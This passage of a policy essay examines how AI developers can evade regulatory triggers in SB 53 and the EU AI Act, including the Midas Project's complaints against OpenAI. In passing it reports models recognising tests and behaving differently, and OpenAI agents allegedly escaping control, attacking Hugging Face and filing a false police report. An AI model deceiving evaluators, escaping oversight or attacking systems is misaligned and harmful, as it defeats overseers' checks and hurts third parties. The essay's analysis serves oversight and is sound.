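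Companies also distill models for ordinary business reasons, because small models are cheaper to run, so distillation is weak evidence that a company intended to evade the rules. A law could count the teacher's compute towards the student's, but it would then cover many harmless small models, including some that run on a phone. The EU's power to designate a model below the threshold is a better solution because it lets officials pick out the few students that are dangerous.

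Dividing the work among companies is easier to stop. One company might train a model with 6×10²⁵ FLOP and hand it to a sister company, which adds another 6×10²⁵ of reinforcement learning. SB 53 adds later training to the original run, so on a natural reading the second company has a model at 1.2×10²⁶. The Commission similarly adds up the compute of models that a developer merges. SB 53 also adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own, so moving revenue to a subsidiary wouldn't work. The remaining gap is for independent companies, such as a laboratory with little revenue that licenses its models to an unrelated seller.

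### Choosing one's own threshold and tests

Under a capability trigger, the developer often writes the threshold, runs the test and judges the result. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, collects examples in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first scaling policy and wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors carried on. Karnofsky doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but any developer with a strict framework has the same motive to declare that its systems fall below the threshold.

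The simplest way for a company to avoid a demanding trigger is to leave it out of its safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Low scores don't prove bad faith, since the study acknowledges that they may be natural.

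A company can also keep its stricter promises out of the document that the law enforces. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework just before SB 53 took effect, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Its more detailed scaling policy stayed voluntary. Anthropic could fairly answer that SB 53 never required it to turn every voluntary promise into a legal one, but fining companies for breaking promises still gives them a reason to promise less.

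Weak testing is another way to evade a capability trigger. In February 2026, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, Google pointed to those of the older model, and later said it had run further safety tests. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which is plausible but rests mainly on the timing.

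xAI's case is easier to check because its framework contained a number. The company had said it would not release a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent, and explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking at 49 percent. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone would typically move a score near 50 percent by about 1.6 points, so 49 is hardly different from the limit. xAI may have made the model more honest, or it may have kept adjusting the model until it passed. The published score would look the same.

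Outside evaluators don't remove the problem if the developer chooses them. Suppose a model has crossed a threshold, and each evaluator has a 20 percent chance of wrongly clearing it. A developer that privately hires three independent evaluators and publishes only the most favourable report has a 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent, chance of getting a clean result. No case of such evaluator shopping in AI has been documented, but secret contracts would hide it. Finance had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. Requiring developers to disclose every evaluation they commission would remove most of the advantage, as would letting the regulator assign the evaluator.

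A model can also defeat a test without its developer's help, by recognising the test and behaving differently.

### The Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI

The first public dispute over whether a company had broken its own framework under SB 53 began in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it had rated High for cyberattack. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required such models to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning protections against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages its work. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog, had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them.

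OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. In its system card for the model, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and wrote that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a High cyber rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had no evidence that the model had this ability, but admitted that it had no robust test for it and had relied on proxies.

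The evidence in the system card is mixed. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it continue to make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI wrote that its simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". It also conceded that its internal monitoring, which reviewed activity only afterwards, could not prevent harm as a formal safety case for internal use would require.

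The complaint depends largely on how to read the framework. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written when the text was new, had already treated a cyber rating as the trigger for these safeguards. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote on X that the text did not look ambiguous to him, according to Nolan, and Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. Their reading of the text seems better, but OpenAI may still be truthfully describing what it meant, since careless drafting can produce the same sentence as evasive drafting.

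The question came back in July, when Nolan reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models* that Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, had asked where the safeguards were now that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face over several days. Johnston argued that the attack plainly showed long-range autonomy, so safeguards would be required even under OpenAI's narrower reading. But in May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework and named it as the document that SB 53 requires. Nolan had described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in February, but in July she described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary.

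The Midas Project's second complaint concerned OpenAI's new Frontier Governance Framework, which sorts risks into tiers from one to three. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported on 14 September that the watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI again said it was confident it complied. It described the Preparedness Framework, under which it had rated Astra Critical for cyberattack, as the foundation of its approach, and the Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices fit the law.

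The framework's text gives OpenAI some discretion, since OpenAI promised to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and defined none for harmful manipulation. For cyberattack, a reader can work out Astra's tier, because the description of Tier 3 closely follows the Critical threshold. The complaint is strongest on loss of control. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of that risk and publishes details of its assessments when a model launches. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no loss-of-control assessment, so the results OpenAI published under that framework would not include one. OpenAI may have assessed the risk without publishing the results, but that would still break its promise to publish details.

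No official finding on either complaint has become public. In February the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The office later announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly, alongside its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In November it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had failed to follow its own internal policies, an allegation similar to the watchdog's. But the office sued under the unfair competition and nuisance statutes, and the suit's caption does not cite SB 53.

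The complaints show a weakness in triggers that developers write for themselves. OpenAI stated the missing condition in the same document that announced the model, so the public learned what the trigger meant only when it did not take effect. OpenAI could also have lawfully narrowed the rule beforehand, because SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks if they publish their reasons. Johnston, whom Nolan quoted in February, said this is why the law sets a very low floor.

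The law also rewards vague drafting. A result of 71.9 percent was clearly over xAI's limit of 50, but a promise to act "where appropriate" is nearly impossible to break. Fines are at most $1 million per violation, so a company may not fear them much, but its lawyers will still prefer the vaguer wording. In contract law, courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. If regulators read safety frameworks the same way, developers would have a reason to write clearly, though they could still avoid violations by clearly promising very little.

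Publication still helped, because it let a small nonprofit find both discrepancies without a subpoena or access to the models, largely by comparing documents that OpenAI had to publish.

### Disclaiming a use

The maker of a general-purpose tool can try to avoid a use trigger by forbidding the use in its terms of service. Under the EU's AI Act, a system's tier depends on its intended purpose, which the provider describes. A chatbot company could sell to personnel departments and try to avoid the duties that come with ranking job applicants by forbidding that use in its terms, without checking whether customers comply. xAI similarly defended its coding model by relying on the model's stated purpose to avoid the company's own limit.

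Direct evidence of sham disclaimers is scarce because only the provider can see whether people use a product in ways its terms rule out. The nearest precedent is the earlier New York law, under which few companies judged themselves covered, though some of the rest may have been right that it didn't apply to them.

An honest disclaimer can read the same as one written to evade the rule. A small firm that sells a writing assistant may sincerely not want employers to use it for hiring, and it would be unfair to burden the firm because one customer ignored the terms. A good rule would depend on what the provider did about the forbidden use. If its sales staff demonstrate the product to recruiters, or its logs show thousands of CVs arriving each day, the disclaimer should be ignored. The EU already considers sales material when deciding a system's purpose, and its ban on nude-image generators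 goes further by covering foreseeable results when a provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

### Not finding the harm

A company can avoid a harm trigger by never learning of the harm, and SB 53 already rewards poor monitoring because its reporting deadline runs from discovery. Lawsuits also discourage monitoring, because a developer that counts its failures can have the count used against it. The California Attorney General's Office is doing this to OpenAI, which it alleges admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

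It is much harder to show that anybody has deliberately avoided looking. The state accuses OpenAI of having "ignored or missed" the signs that its agents had escaped, which could mean either evasion or an honest mistake. OpenAI says that an internal team noticed the activity in May and that leaders did not understand it in July. This account fits carelessness at least as well as evasion.

Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI subsidiaries in November. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, several of the companies were investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar losses of control. Examples include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia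 police. These are allegations, and the total probably mixes serious events with trivial ones. If the total is roughly right, most of the incidents became known only because companies went back and looked for them.

A developer that finds an incident can class it as something the law doesn't cover. Under OpenAI's governance framework, the company analyses each incident and reports it if it concludes that the law requires a report. California's exclusion for evaluations that test deception gives a developer a reason to describe doubtful activity as such a test. Outsiders cannot check the classification because they never hear about the event. In the Hugging Face case, the state agreed that no report was due, so that gap came from the legislature's wording.

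The FRONTIER Act's clock starts when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so companies would gain less by investigating slowly. This would not help if a company had never collected the information needed to justify that belief. Legislators could start the clock when a competent developer would have known, or require a minimum level of monitoring. They could also promise companies lighter penalties for incidents they report promptly, as aviation does for near misses, so that companies are better off counting incidents honestly than not knowing about them.

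### Comparing the countermeasures

| Countermeasure | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed independent verifiers | Weak tests, convenient readings, poor monitoring | Few qualified evaluators and no settled methods |
| Whistleblower protection | Hidden compute figures, ignored warnings | Needs an employee who knows and is willing to speak |
| Triggers joined by "or" | Staying under a single threshold | More false alarms |
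| Anti-avoidance rule | Artificial splitting of companies or training runs | Needs proof of purpose |

Independent verification would catch more of these evasions than any other safeguard, because verifiers could see records that outsiders cannot. The June draft of the Great American AI Act, as described by the Future of Privacy Forum, would have required large developers to hire a licensed verifier within a year and again every six months. The verifier would have received unredacted material and reported any limits on its work, which would have exposed a deliberately narrow assignment. Officials could have ordered an extra audit after an incident. Illinois requires audits without licensing the auditors, and Virginia has commissioned a study of licensing.

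A licence sets a minimum standard for evaluators, but it doesn't end evaluator shopping, because the draft would still let the developer choose among licensed evaluators. The supply of evaluators is a more immediate problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which comments on an OpenAI policy blueprint, notes that neither the methods for evaluating severe risks nor a body of certified assessors exists yet, and predicts that building them will take years.

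Gallagher adds that an auditor who checks a company against a weak framework will report that the company passed. She suggests copying American accounting, in which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises an expert nonprofit board that writes the standards. That would address the flaw that both complaints exposed. But a standards board would be slower than a developer, which can revise its own threshold at once, and the board would have to keep up with models that change every couple of months.

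Whistleblowers can reveal facts that no published document contains, such as a decision to stop a training run at 9.5×10²⁵ FLOP. California and Illinois require developers to tell the relevant employees about their rights and give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The federal draft only banned retaliation against employees who lawfully reported violations of federal AI law. Stopping just short of a threshold is not a violation, so the draft might not have protected an employee who exposed it.

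Combining triggers can make evasion easier or harder, depending on whether the law joins them with "and" or "or". If a law applies only to developers with high compute *and* high revenue, a company can escape it by avoiding either. If it applies to developers with high compute *or* high spending, a company must avoid both, so a laboratory that spends $2 billion a year cannot escape by distilling another firm's model to reduce its compute. However, the "or" rule also covers more harmless developers.

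Tax law offers a way to separate evasion from honest change. Since 2010, the American tax code has recognised certain transactions only if they meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from the tax saved and the taxpayer had a substantial purpose other than saving tax. A more cautious British rule from 2013 applies only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as reasonable, and an independent panel gives its opinion on cases.

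A similar rule for AI would let a regulator ignore a step whose main purpose was to avoid a safety duty. If two sister companies each trained half of one model only to avoid the duty, the regulator would treat them as one developer. The rule would allow DeepSeek's savings on training compute, because they are a real economic gain. It would also allow most distillation, which has an obvious business reason even when it removes a duty, so the regulator would still need the power to designate individual models. Companies would object that they couldn't know in advance which plans were lawful, but the narrower British wording would remove much of that uncertainty.

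The hard part would be proving evasion. Tax authorities start with a return that every company must file, but most AI developers have never had to report their compute figures to anyone. A regulator would have to get evidence of purpose from internal messages, which it could subpoena if it already suspected something, or from an employee who had read them.
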